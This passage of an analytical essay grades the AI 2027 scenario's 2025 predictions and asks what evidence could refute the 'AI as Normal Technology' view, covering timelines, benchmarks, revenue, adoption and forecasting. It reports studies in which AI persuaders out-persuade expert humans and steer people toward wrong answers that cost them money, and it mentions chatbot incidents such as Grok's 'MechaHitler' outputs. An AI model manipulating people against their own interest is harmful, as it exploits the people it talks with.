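With the multiplier m at 0.65, coding automation takes 2.7 years and arrives in late 2027. Superintelligence, which comes 2.75 years into the scenario, arrives in mid-2029. Both dates assume that m stays constant, but the authors expect computing power for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. When they allowed for this, the dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

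SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that a model has to fix, shows how a single multiplier is calculated. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The score rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, so the simplest calculation gives a multiplier of 2.5/13, or about 0.19. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88% for the end of 2025, when the result was 81%.

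*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from the autumn of 2025, gave a much more favorable result, with the scenario only about a month ahead of events. It accepted SWE-bench scores of 80% and above, which models could reach by making several attempts in parallel and choosing the best. With a score of 80%, the multiplier for this item rises from 0.19 to about 0.6. Either rule is defensible, but the prediction should have specified which one applied. Even a one-month delay implies a multiplier of about 0.8, because the check found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, so five months of predicted progress had taken six.

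### One year of events, several grades

The AI Futures Project's headline result for 2025 was a multiplier of about 0.65. To get it, the authors sorted their 15 numerical predictions into categories, found a value for each category and then combined those values. Depending on the details, this gave between 0.58 and 0.66. When they combined the individual predictions directly, the mean was 0.75 and the median 0.84. Applying the formula above to each grade gives these dates:

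| Multiplier | How the authors got it | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Categories, lowest result | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline estimate | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of single predictions | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The choice of average shifts the forecast date for coding automation by about a year and for superintelligence by about a year and a half, even with full agreement about what happened in 2025.

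The time-horizon item was uncertain for another reason. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed of a central trajectory from AI 2027's April 2025 model, chosen from those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the graph originally published contained an error, and against its curve the multiplier was only 0.66. Anyone who had copied that curve into an update condition would have counted the result as a clear sign of slower progress, even though it was on schedule according to the model itself. The grading rightly reported both values. A forecaster can avoid this problem by storing the numbers behind a curve along with the picture.

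### The disputed uplift score

The lowest score people argued about was for uplift in AI software research. In his newsletter Second Thoughts, Newman called this the most important part of the forecast and wrote that uplift was "only 17%" of the predicted level. He thought the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected things with no direct relation to real-world capability, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

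Kokotajlo and Lifland gave replies that don't quite agree. Kokotajlo said the figure was so low because they had originally overestimated uplift. He said the slope of the line was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line was lower. Lifland gave the same explanation, but added that the 17% meant progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a multiplier of 0.83 rather than 0.17.

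The February post supports 0.17. According to the post, the estimates of uplift for the end of 2025 were similar to the original estimates for the start of the scenario. Uplift had therefore made hardly any progress from that original starting point, and a multiplier of 0.83 would make no sense. Lifland probably misspoke. Newman's wording was also wrong, because the figure compares rates of progress, not levels of uplift. He corrected his post after the replies.

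An example with invented numbers shows how the same facts can yield such a low score. Suppose the authors predicted that uplift would rise from 1.3 to 1.6 during the rest of 2025, and later decided that it really rose from 1.05 to 1.35. The rise of 0.3 matches their prediction. But if they measure from the original 1.3, uplift rose by only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction.

The forecast for coding automation depends on whether the score reflects slow growth or a late start. If uplift at the end of 2025 was at the level AI 2027 had assumed for April 2025, it was about nine months behind. If it stays nine months behind, coding automation slips from the start of 2027 to that autumn. If uplift were instead growing at 17% of the predicted pace, the formula would put coding automation in 2035. Kokotajlo's case for a late start is stronger, because METR's trial of early-2025 tools, published after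 the scenario, lowered the starting value but did not measure growth since then.

Newman still had a point, because the 2027 dates depend most on uplift, the part of the scenario that the authors could grade least well. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and when a reader of the grading complained about the poor data, one of the authors replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog that they really wished they had better estimates. Newman's argument about benchmarks was weaker, since slow progress on SWE-bench had lowered the overall score rather than raised it.

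### Counting the same evidence twice

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so it makes up almost half of the grade if each prediction counts equally. Computing power was mostly on schedule, which is one reason the grade was higher when predictions were counted individually than when they were grouped by category. The possible exception was the largest training run. The graders' best guess was that no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, from February 2025, but they were very unsure.

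Predictions like these tend to come true or fail together. A company that finishes its data centres on time will probably also have the chips, electricity and spending forecast for the same date. Someone who treats each as separate evidence of fast progress will update much too far.

The rule for several signs makes the mistake visible. For three signs, the combined likelihood ratio is

[P(E1 | F) / P(E1 | S)] × [P(E2 | E1, F) / P(E2 | E1, S)] × [P(E3 | E1, E2, F) / P(E3 | E1, E2, S)]

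Each sign after the first counts only for what it adds to the signs already seen. Suppose each of the three signs, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it is four times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one. If the signs are independent within each scenario, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and a forecaster who began at 30% for the fast scenario ends at 96%. If the first sign instead guarantees the other two in both scenarios, their ratios are both 1, the combined ratio is only 4, and she ends at 63%.

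Most real cases lie in between. Once the first sign has appeared, she might think the second is 90% likely in the fast scenario and 60% likely in the slow one. Once the second has appeared too, she might put the third at 95% and 85%. The combined ratio is 4 × 1.5 × 1.12, or about 6.7, which raises her probability for the fast scenario to 74%. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, but leaving them out means assuming that the signs are independent, which is plainly false for seven forecasts about computing power.

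Sorting predictions into categories reduces the problem. The AI Futures Project also preferred it because most of their uncertainty is about how capable a model a given amount of computing power will produce, so they learn more by tracking capability itself. Cotra's earlier forecasting model supports this reasoning. A retrospective that a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the model had come close on spending and the price of computing power, but had assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Its date for transformative AI was far off even though its hardware forecasts did well.

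However, a category with one shaky estimate can count as much as a category with seven solid ones. The uplift score is the clearest example. The first grading even used a single uplift estimate for two predictions, one about public AI systems and one about OpenBrain's internal ones. The categories are also not independent, since more computing power tends to produce better models, which bring in more revenue.

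### Predictions without numbers

The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule. In mid-2025 the scenario has companies advertising AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, though few people use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and it struggled to attract users. The scenario also has coding agents working more like employees, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $500 million.

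Other predictions missed or were hard to grade. AI 2027 has OpenBrain leading its rivals by three to nine months, but its authors put the real lead among American companies at two months at most. They had also expected no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Gemini telling a user to die. Then Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction covered only behaviour that users had not provoked, and the authors couldn't decide whether this incident counted.

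Forecasters who grade themselves will overlook things. A reader of the grading pointed out that consumers now get the best models about a month after the companies do, while the story had led him to expect that OpenBrain would keep its best model to itself for much longer. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. Another reader objected to the claim that biological-weapons capabilities were on track. The grading had cited the stricter safety levels that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing its stricter level.

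Even an accurate description of 2025 may be weak evidence about 2027. A commenter on Newman's post described AI 2027 as two stories: things go on fairly normally until early 2027, and then AI suddenly takes over most office work. He argued that the first could be true without the second. He has a good case, since clumsy assistants and popular coding tools in 2025 fit the slow scenario nearly as well as the fast one. Newman himself had written that the rival views make the same predictions until AI becomes extremely capable. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could distinguish them before then. He thought there would be such evidence, but that it would need careful interpretation and might include no "obvious smoking guns". Newman then changed his sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much".

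People also disagree about what the numerical predictions measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone can also expect it later because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide. Epoch sees disagreement over this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company whose founders expect slower progress. A grade for AI 2027's benchmark forecasts, good or bad, shouldn't do much to change the mind of someone who distrusts benchmarks.

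### How the authors' forecasts moved

AI 2027 co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines during 2025. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

The grade of 65% meant the scenario had been too fast, but it gave these two forecasters a reason to expect faster progress than they did. Even after allowing for slower growth in computing power, it implied coding automation in mid-2028, earlier than either of them expected. The scenario had been closer to events than their current medians were.

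In April both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo listed four main reasons, and they differ in how much they owe to new evidence:

| Reason | What changed |
|---|---|
| METR's newer version of its time-horizon tests | The measuring instrument |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data |
| A shorter doubling time for horizons, down from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Partly new data, partly the new tests, partly a second look at old data |
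| A lower horizon requirement for the automated coder, down from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo only) | A parameter of the model |

The last change is the most questionable. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of skilled work. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes log2(3), or about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the cut brings the automated coder about six months closer. The effect in his model may differ because it allows doublings to get faster. Lifland moved his date by a similar amount without changing the requirement, so the shift did not depend on the lower requirement.

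Kokotajlo had not said in advance how impressive a model would have to be for him to lower the threshold that the trend had to reach, though it was reasonable to learn from an impressive model. He also counted Opus 4.6 more than once, so his own forecast has the problem of correlated signs. The model's test result was new data and helped to shorten the doubling time, and its general quality led him to lower the threshold.

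Kokotajlo also gave some weight to Claude Code's revenue, which had reached a rate of $2.5 billion a year nine months after the product's release, and to researchers he respected at AI companies, who kept predicting earlier dates for automated research than he did. A reader of his update noticed that the April changes put both authors' forecasts between their original dates and those of late 2025.

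By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.75 the formula puts the automated coder in mid-2027, and at 0.6 in early 2028. Progress had continued, but the project had also changed its grading method. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025, and it estimated public and internal uplift separately. Removing a score as low as SWE-bench's raises the average even if nothing else changes, so the rise from 0.65 doesn't show that progress accelerated.

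The pace multiplier probably should have excluded the prediction about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. This prediction had the largest error in the August grading, because the survey the authors had chosen showed no increase. It is a fair test of AI 2027 as a whole, but public attention doesn't change how fast AI improves, as one of them conceded in the discussion of the August update by Lifland and colleagues. Leaving it out would have produced an earlier date.

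The grading had a small effect on the forecast. Kokotajlo mostly used the date from his model and moved it one month earlier to account for the 75% pace. The forecasters also didn't make their assumption of the fastest feasible development explicit until August, and they admitted that until then their supplementary notes had implied one thing while some of them had assumed another. Any difference between the April and August dates could therefore come partly from a change in the question.

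A reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the August forecast. One author said it hadn't, because they already expect a more powerful model every few months. That is consistent with the conservation rule, since an event everyone expected should not change anyone's forecast. Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not converged and asked which milestones would settle the difference. The people who replied agreed that the gap was worrying but named no milestone. The two colleagues share a model and publish their parameters, but they still had no agreed condition for updating their forecasts.

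The authors' much larger move in November followed METR's study inside Anthropic and had little to do with the scenario's scorecard.

### The markers for the end of 2026

In February the authors named four measures they would follow closely and gave AI 2027's values for the end of 2026. The leading company would have annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. AI would be speeding up AI software research by a factor of 1.9. The 80% time horizon would be about three work weeks. They warned that even with results for all four measures, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether AI's rapid takeoff would begin in 2027.

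The revenue marker has almost certainly come true. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Anthropic's had reached $47 billion by May 2026. The authors assume that the leader's revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year. Even at fivefold growth, Anthropic's would have passed $55 billion about five weeks later.

Kokotajlo considers revenue important because he thinks it is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". Newman accepted that revenue was enormous for such a young technology, at about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together in the spring. But he also thought it was very low for models as capable as their benchmark scores suggested, and took this as a sign that businesses were having trouble putting AI to use. Neither man had said beforehand how much revenue would be consistent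 with the slow scenario. If a forecaster had thought revenue of $55 billion was 90% likely in the fast scenario and 40% likely in the slow one, the likelihood ratio would be 2.25, and her probability for the fast scenario would rise from 30% to 49%. If she had thought it 80% likely in the slow scenario, her probability would hardly change.

The valuation marker looks much less likely to come true. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario had reached in June. In spring 2026, Lifland wrote that valuations were about on trend, because the scenario had $1 trillion for April and both leading companies were trading slightly above that on secondary markets, where investors resell private shares. Official valuations were lower, at $852 billion for OpenAI and about $380 billion for Anthropic. Lifland called a reader's suggestion of $2 trillion for the end of the year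 reasonable, but that is below the marker.

He also found that AI 2027 shows $3 trillion for December 2026, not the $2.5 trillion in the February post. A result of $2.7 trillion would count as a hit or a miss depending on which figure the judge used. The judge would also have to choose whether to take the valuation from the last funding round, resale prices or press reports of the next round, which can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

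Valuation is weaker evidence than revenue because it mainly reflects what investors expect. If reading forecasts convinces them that progress will be fast, valuations rise without any new evidence about AI. The ratio of valuation to revenue is more useful. The February post's figures for the end of 2026 imply a company worth 45 times its annual revenue, while OpenAI was worth about 25 times its annual revenue in late 2025. Investors were paying for a good deal of growth, but less than the scenario implies.

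Uplift may come very close to its marker. The estimated factor of about 1.7, based on METR's November figures, is uncertain enough that the true value could be 1.9. But the estimate covers overall progress at one company, while the marker covers software research at the leading company, so a judge would have to convert one into the other.

The time-horizon marker may never be graded. METR's present tasks are too short to measure horizons of several weeks, as the authors foresaw when they wrote that horizons would become harder to measure. They also gave two different values. The model behind AI 2027 gives three work weeks, or 120 hours, while a trajectory of the same speed in their newer model reaches about a work year, or roughly 2,000 hours, by the end of 2026. The second value is 17 times the first, a gap of about 16 months at four months per doubling. A reader asked in February which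 of them was the prediction. A horizon of two months would be ahead of schedule by the first value and far behind by the second, so even a perfect measurement would not settle the grade until the authors chose between them.

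## What would count against the slow view

*AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known case for slow progress, contains hardly any numbers that critics can check, while *AI 2027* contains plenty. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published the essay in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades.

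### The chain from invention to effect

The slow view's central claim is that a new capability has to pass through several slow steps before it affects society, so speeding up the first step does little to speed up the last. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis in Newman's newsletter, lists four steps: invention, innovation (turning the invention into products), adoption, and diffusion, which here means changes to organisations, laws and norms. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan calls the last step adaptation and uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the product, and people who make simple apps with that editor are the early adopters. Adaptation would mean a world of extremely personalised software.

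Each step depends on different things. In O'Reilly's *What Do We Mean by “Normal Technology”?*, Narayanan explains that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves. The last step is the least predictable because it often needs many parties to act together. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

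Narayanan also thinks the later steps limit the first. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), he argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious trials on real roads.

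AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. If so, the limit comes from how much data today's AI needs, and that could change. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. Still, AI that learned new work from a few examples would count against the slow view, because much of the speed limit would disappear.

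### Why they tell readers not to move

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people were disappointed, and interest in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned these new readers that they might have misunderstood it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep growing quickly, so a breakthrough would not count against their view, just as a weak model does not support it.

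In the terms used so far, they claim that the likelihood ratio is 1. Whether that is right depends on which possibilities a reader is comparing. Besides the fast and slow scenarios there is a third possibility, in which capabilities grow fast and their effects arrive slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives the three possibilities 30%, 30% and 40%. She thinks a year of disappointing models has a 20% chance if capabilities are growing fast and a 60% chance if they are not. Her forecast then changes as follows, with rounded figures:

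| Capabilities | Effects | Before | After a disappointing year | After a year of breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 30% | 17% | 38% |
| Fast | Slow | 30% | 17% | 38% |
| Slow | Slow | 40% | 67% | 25% |

The first two rows stay equal in every column, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't learn how fast a capability spreads once it exists from the quality of new models. But the total chance of slow effects rises from 70% to 83% after the bad year and falls to about 63% after the good one. Someone who only wants to know whether AI will transform the economy soon should therefore change her estimate a little in either case. She should change it much less after a single product release than after a whole year of them.

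Narayanan and Kapoor already accept the middle row, so it isn't a compromise with them, though people looking for one between the two camps often arrive there. They also warn that mixing two different causal accounts tends to produce an inconsistent one. They concede that, as a consequence, if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale, which other forecasters rarely mention.

They also decline to write dated scenarios. When AI 2027 asks what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025, but they refuse to answer the same question about 2035 or 2045. They argue that people in the 1770s could have thought usefully about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They add that the outcome depends on what people and institutions choose to do, so their essay is partly advice. Their best evidence is a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo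 wrote in 2021. It was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about the direction of the social effects.

These are good reasons not to write a story about 2045, but they don't justify withholding probabilities. Someone can give the chance that AI will do a tenth of all office work by 2035 without describing that world. The AI Futures Project could not get a date from the two authors, so it guessed a delay of 50 to 100 years based on their analogy with industrialisation and electrification.

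### Whether anything could refute it

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis very weak and say many readers find it almost tautological. The thesis is compatible with fast or slow progress in the lab and with large or small harms. They even say human choices could lead to a future like AI 2027. Readers can fairly ask what the thesis rules out.

Narayanan answered a version of this objection in his conversation with Cotra. He thinks the clear yes-or-no questions that forecasters like are usually too narrow to test a whole worldview. He would rather list indicators for each view, gather the data, and let people judge which view fits better. He says his claim about the speed limit is too loose for a prediction site, but people can still test it with more work.

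That is a reasonable way to compare large theories, and few useful forecasts would pass Popper's stricter test anyway. But it only works if someone states, before the results come in, how probable each indicator is under each view.

Kapoor and Narayanan run a leaderboard for AI agents, and they want to turn it into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. They say that crossing these thresholds would test their ideas about barriers much more severely. This is the right way to test a causal chain, because it measures time from when the capability arrives. For example, an update condition might count the years between agents being able to reliably prepare ordinary tax returns and agents preparing half of them. Two years would be strong evidence against the slow view, and fifteen would be strong evidence for it. Kapoor and Narayanan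 have not set such numbers.

### What they did put at risk

Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor have named quite a few observations that would count against their view. Four of the eight in the table come from Narayanan's answers to Cotra, so they apply more clearly to him than to Kapoor. These are the ones about the assistant, the small team's agent, the skill learned in the laboratory and the handing over of decisions.

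| Observation | Stated effect | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop and deploy strong AGI | The view has failed or is no longer useful | About 2035 |
| A general-purpose assistant works without special setup | A big shift in Narayanan's view | 2025 or 2026 |
| A small team builds a reliable agent, however slow and expensive | "Super convincing" | None |
| AI learns a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory | The most convincing kind of experiment | None |
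| AI companies hand broad decisions to AI | A substantial change in Narayanan's view | None |
| AI repeatedly improves itself | The thesis is more likely wrong | None |
| AI clearly beats trained people at geopolitical forecasting | A failed prediction | None |
| AI clearly beats trained people at getting others to act against their own interest | A failed prediction | None |

The first condition comes from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which both teams wrote with the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They define strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Its arrival within the decade would settle the argument against the slow view. Its failure to arrive would be weaker evidence for the slow view. Suppose strong AGI has a 60% chance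 of arriving by 2035 under the fast scenario and almost none under the slow one. If it hasn't arrived by then, a forecaster who began with 30% on the fast scenario should lower that to about 15%.

The wording also means Narayanan and Kapoor could say that an impressive system still inside a company hasn't met the condition. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and they don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory. They have argued elsewhere that we might not recognise AGI even after someone built it.

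The assistant that Cotra asked Narayanan about in April 2025 is due now. It would be able to send emails and book flights, and Narayanan would want to use it himself. Claude Cowork and its rivals are much closer to this than anything available at the time, but neither speaker said how reliable the assistant had to be, and agents still fail at messy work. Narayanan is the natural judge. If he decides that no such assistant exists, that would be very little evidence against the fast view, because its best-known defenders said in the joint article that they wouldn't be that surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

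Cotra described the deference condition in more detail, imagining that she could see inside the AI companies and found that AI had reached the level of a team leader, handled purchasing and moved large sums of money. METR has since looked inside one company, but its headline findings are about productivity and pace rather than who makes the decisions. Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, is that executives might defer to many narrow systems instead of one general one. That would look similar from outside but be much less of a problem for the slow view.

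Narayanan and Kapoor's condition about self-improvement fits badly with their advice to ignore breakthroughs. They say that self-improvement isn't a crux for them, because better technical design can't overcome bottlenecks outside the system. But in a footnote they say they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. If they mean the footnote, good evidence of progress towards self-improvement should lower their confidence a little before it happens, and a reader who becomes slightly less confident in the slow view after METR's report hasn't misunderstood them.

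### Persuasion

The original essay made two concrete predictions about the limits of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think chance and missing information cause most of the error in both areas, and that people are already near the limit of what is possible.

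*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

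Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. The best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points, and the 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3. The debaters had voted on which issues to use and had about eight hours of paid research, and the best of them could win £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points, moving opinion by about 13. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

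The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters vanished only when the researchers cut its message length and speed to human levels (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

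In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

Read literally, the prediction narrowly survives these results. The debaters and canvassers were certainly trained, a lead of 4.6 points over people who managed 8.3 is meaningful, and donating money is an action, even if changing an opinion isn't. But the prediction was about acting against self-interest, and although a donation leaves the donor poorer, someone who wants to help children and does so hasn't acted against her own interest in the usual sense. The experiments also tested people working alone and without live tools, whereas the prediction was mainly about teams with tools.

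An earlier study comes closer to showing that AI can persuade people against their own interest. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had AI and human persuaders steer people towards right or wrong answers. When the AI steered them towards wrong answers, they became less accurate and earned less money. But the human persuaders had cash bonuses rather than professional training. A later version, retitled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, reported that the AI's advantage depended on the model and on whether it was telling the truth, and shrank over repeated interactions.

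Each study has a feature the other lacks, and a decisive experiment would combine them. AI and teams of professional persuaders with simple tools would each try to talk people into choices that cost them money for no benefit. Given the results so far, it would be surprising if the humans won.

The evidence counts more against the reasoning behind the prediction than against its wording. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that computation gives AI a decisive speed advantage in chess but not in forecasting, and they treated persuasion like forecasting. In text conversations, however, speed turned out to be a decisive advantage. They could answer that the tie between people and AI at equal speed supports their view, because it suggests that people already choose their words about as well as an AI can. That is a fair point about skill, but nobody who uses AI to persuade people will slow it down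 to match human speed.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, thinks it is good news for human reasonableness that facts persuade people. If he is right, an AI that persuades people by supplying more facts may lose much of its advantage when the facts don't support its position. The weaker results for untruthful persuasion would be consistent with this.

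In May 2026, shortly before the persuasion study appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan explained in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* why such findings needn't change their view of the economy. They expect jobs to change slowly because organisations adopt AI slowly. Attackers, they note, don't have to wait for that adoption, so the argument about misuse rests on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Evidence of superhuman persuasion therefore bears mainly on their argument about risk, and someone could accept all of it and still expect work to change slowly.

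### Forecasting

The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. Someone might have thought the best possible forecasters were professional pundits in 1980, or individual superforecasters in 2010, but teams with better tools later beat both. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant a human level that rises as people's data and tools, including AI, improve, rather than a fixed biological one.

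That reply creates a problem for the test. If the human team may use the latest AI, it can copy the AI's answer, so the AI can hardly ever outperform it. The original prediction avoids this by specifying "simple automated tools", and a judge should hold the authors to that wording.

"Meaningfully" also needs a number. Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event really has a probability p given everything anyone could know, a forecaster who says q can expect a score of

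p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Part of a forecaster's expected Brier score comes from the unpredictability of the event itself, and only the rest reflects skill. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 65% expects 0.2125, which is about 1% worse. If good human teams are usually this close, even a perfect AI could not beat them by much, and detecting the difference would take a very large number of questions. A gap of 10% or 20% over several hundred questions would refute the claim that people are near the limit.

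An AI's win in a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, falls well short of that. A ranking doesn't show the margin of victory, and the prediction concerned teams working on geopolitics, not individual entrants in an open contest. The win could also be luck. If five AI systems and 20 people were all equally skilled, an AI would have a 20% chance of winning each season and a 74% chance of winning at least one of six. A first win was therefore likely even if AI had only matched the best humans, which the prediction allows. Wins season after season would be much harder to reconcile with the prediction.

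### What the adoption figures can show

The third possibility, that capabilities advance quickly but their effects arrive slowly, makes adoption data more informative than benchmark scores. But the two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. The AI Futures Project says AI is apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor completely disagree, and say that each side becomes more certain as the evidence accumulates.

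Much of the dispute comes from counting different things. The share of people who use AI suggests a much bigger change than the share of working hours they use it for. A study cited in the original essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The study put the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which works out at a 25% gain in the hours when people used it.

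An update condition that said only "most doctors use AI" would come out differently depending on the survey. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before. Both can be accurate, since the surveys asked about different uses. Yes-or-no questions like the one the US Census Bureau asks firms have the same weakness, because a company that uses AI to summarise one meeting a month counts as much as one that has rebuilt its work around AI.

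Narayanan and Kapoor want to measure how long people use AI and what for. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. This is good evidence that people can ignore a better capability even when it is one click away. But use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change removed in one day a barrier that had lasted most of a year. Product changes will remove some other barriers to adoption just as quickly, but not barriers such as medical liability and regulation.

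The AI Futures Project's deeper objection is that average use may not matter. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed retail. In the fast scenario, the important users are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military, and the companies are highly skilled and have few rules to slow them down. Slow adoption by hospitals would then give us almost no evidence about whether AI was about to automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the companies have internal bottlenecks too, and the gap METR found between Anthropic's staff productivity and its pace of progress gives them some support.

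National statistics have fitted the slow view so far. Kapoor and Narayanan recount the journalist Derek Thompson's argument in spring 2026 that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but rejects their relaxed view of the risks. However, the AI 2027 team agrees that AI will spread gradually and behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They too would have predicted an ordinary labour market in spring 2026, so the statistics are about equally likely under either view and can't yet separate them.

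Productivity data would be more useful if they tracked one kind of work from production to use. In software, for example, one could compare how much code programmers write with AI, how many finished products they release and how many people use them. If all three rose together, the barriers would be weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor think, while a rise in the amount of code alone would show the bottleneck they expect.

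They still follow capabilities in the meantime. In May 2026 they examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released it, the code or the logs. Still, they counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. That evidence is consistent with their view, which doesn't depend on agents being weak.

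### When both views predict the same things

A July 2025 workshop supports Newman's claim that the two views barely diverge until strong AGI arrives. Members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They all thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028 but might still fail at everyday errands in 2029. They expected that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and strong AGI would probably not have arrived.

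AI beating another benchmark is close to the worst choice of update condition. Both camps expect it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 however dramatic the result is. A forecaster who shortens her timelines after such a result may have a good reason, but the result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

Lifland's reply, that evidence will appear earlier but need careful interpretation, is more convincing for some measurements than for others. The joint article contains one disagreement that should show up before strong AGI. AI 2027 treats certain benchmarks of research and software work as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such benchmarks are poor measures of the real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. So the two sides should expect different results when a model with superhuman scores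 takes over a research job. They should also differ on how well skills transfer from simulations to messy tasks, how much people inside companies defer to AI, and how long capabilities take to be put to use. Testing any of this requires access that outsiders rarely have or experiments they can rarely run, which explains why the public evidence looks so uninformative.

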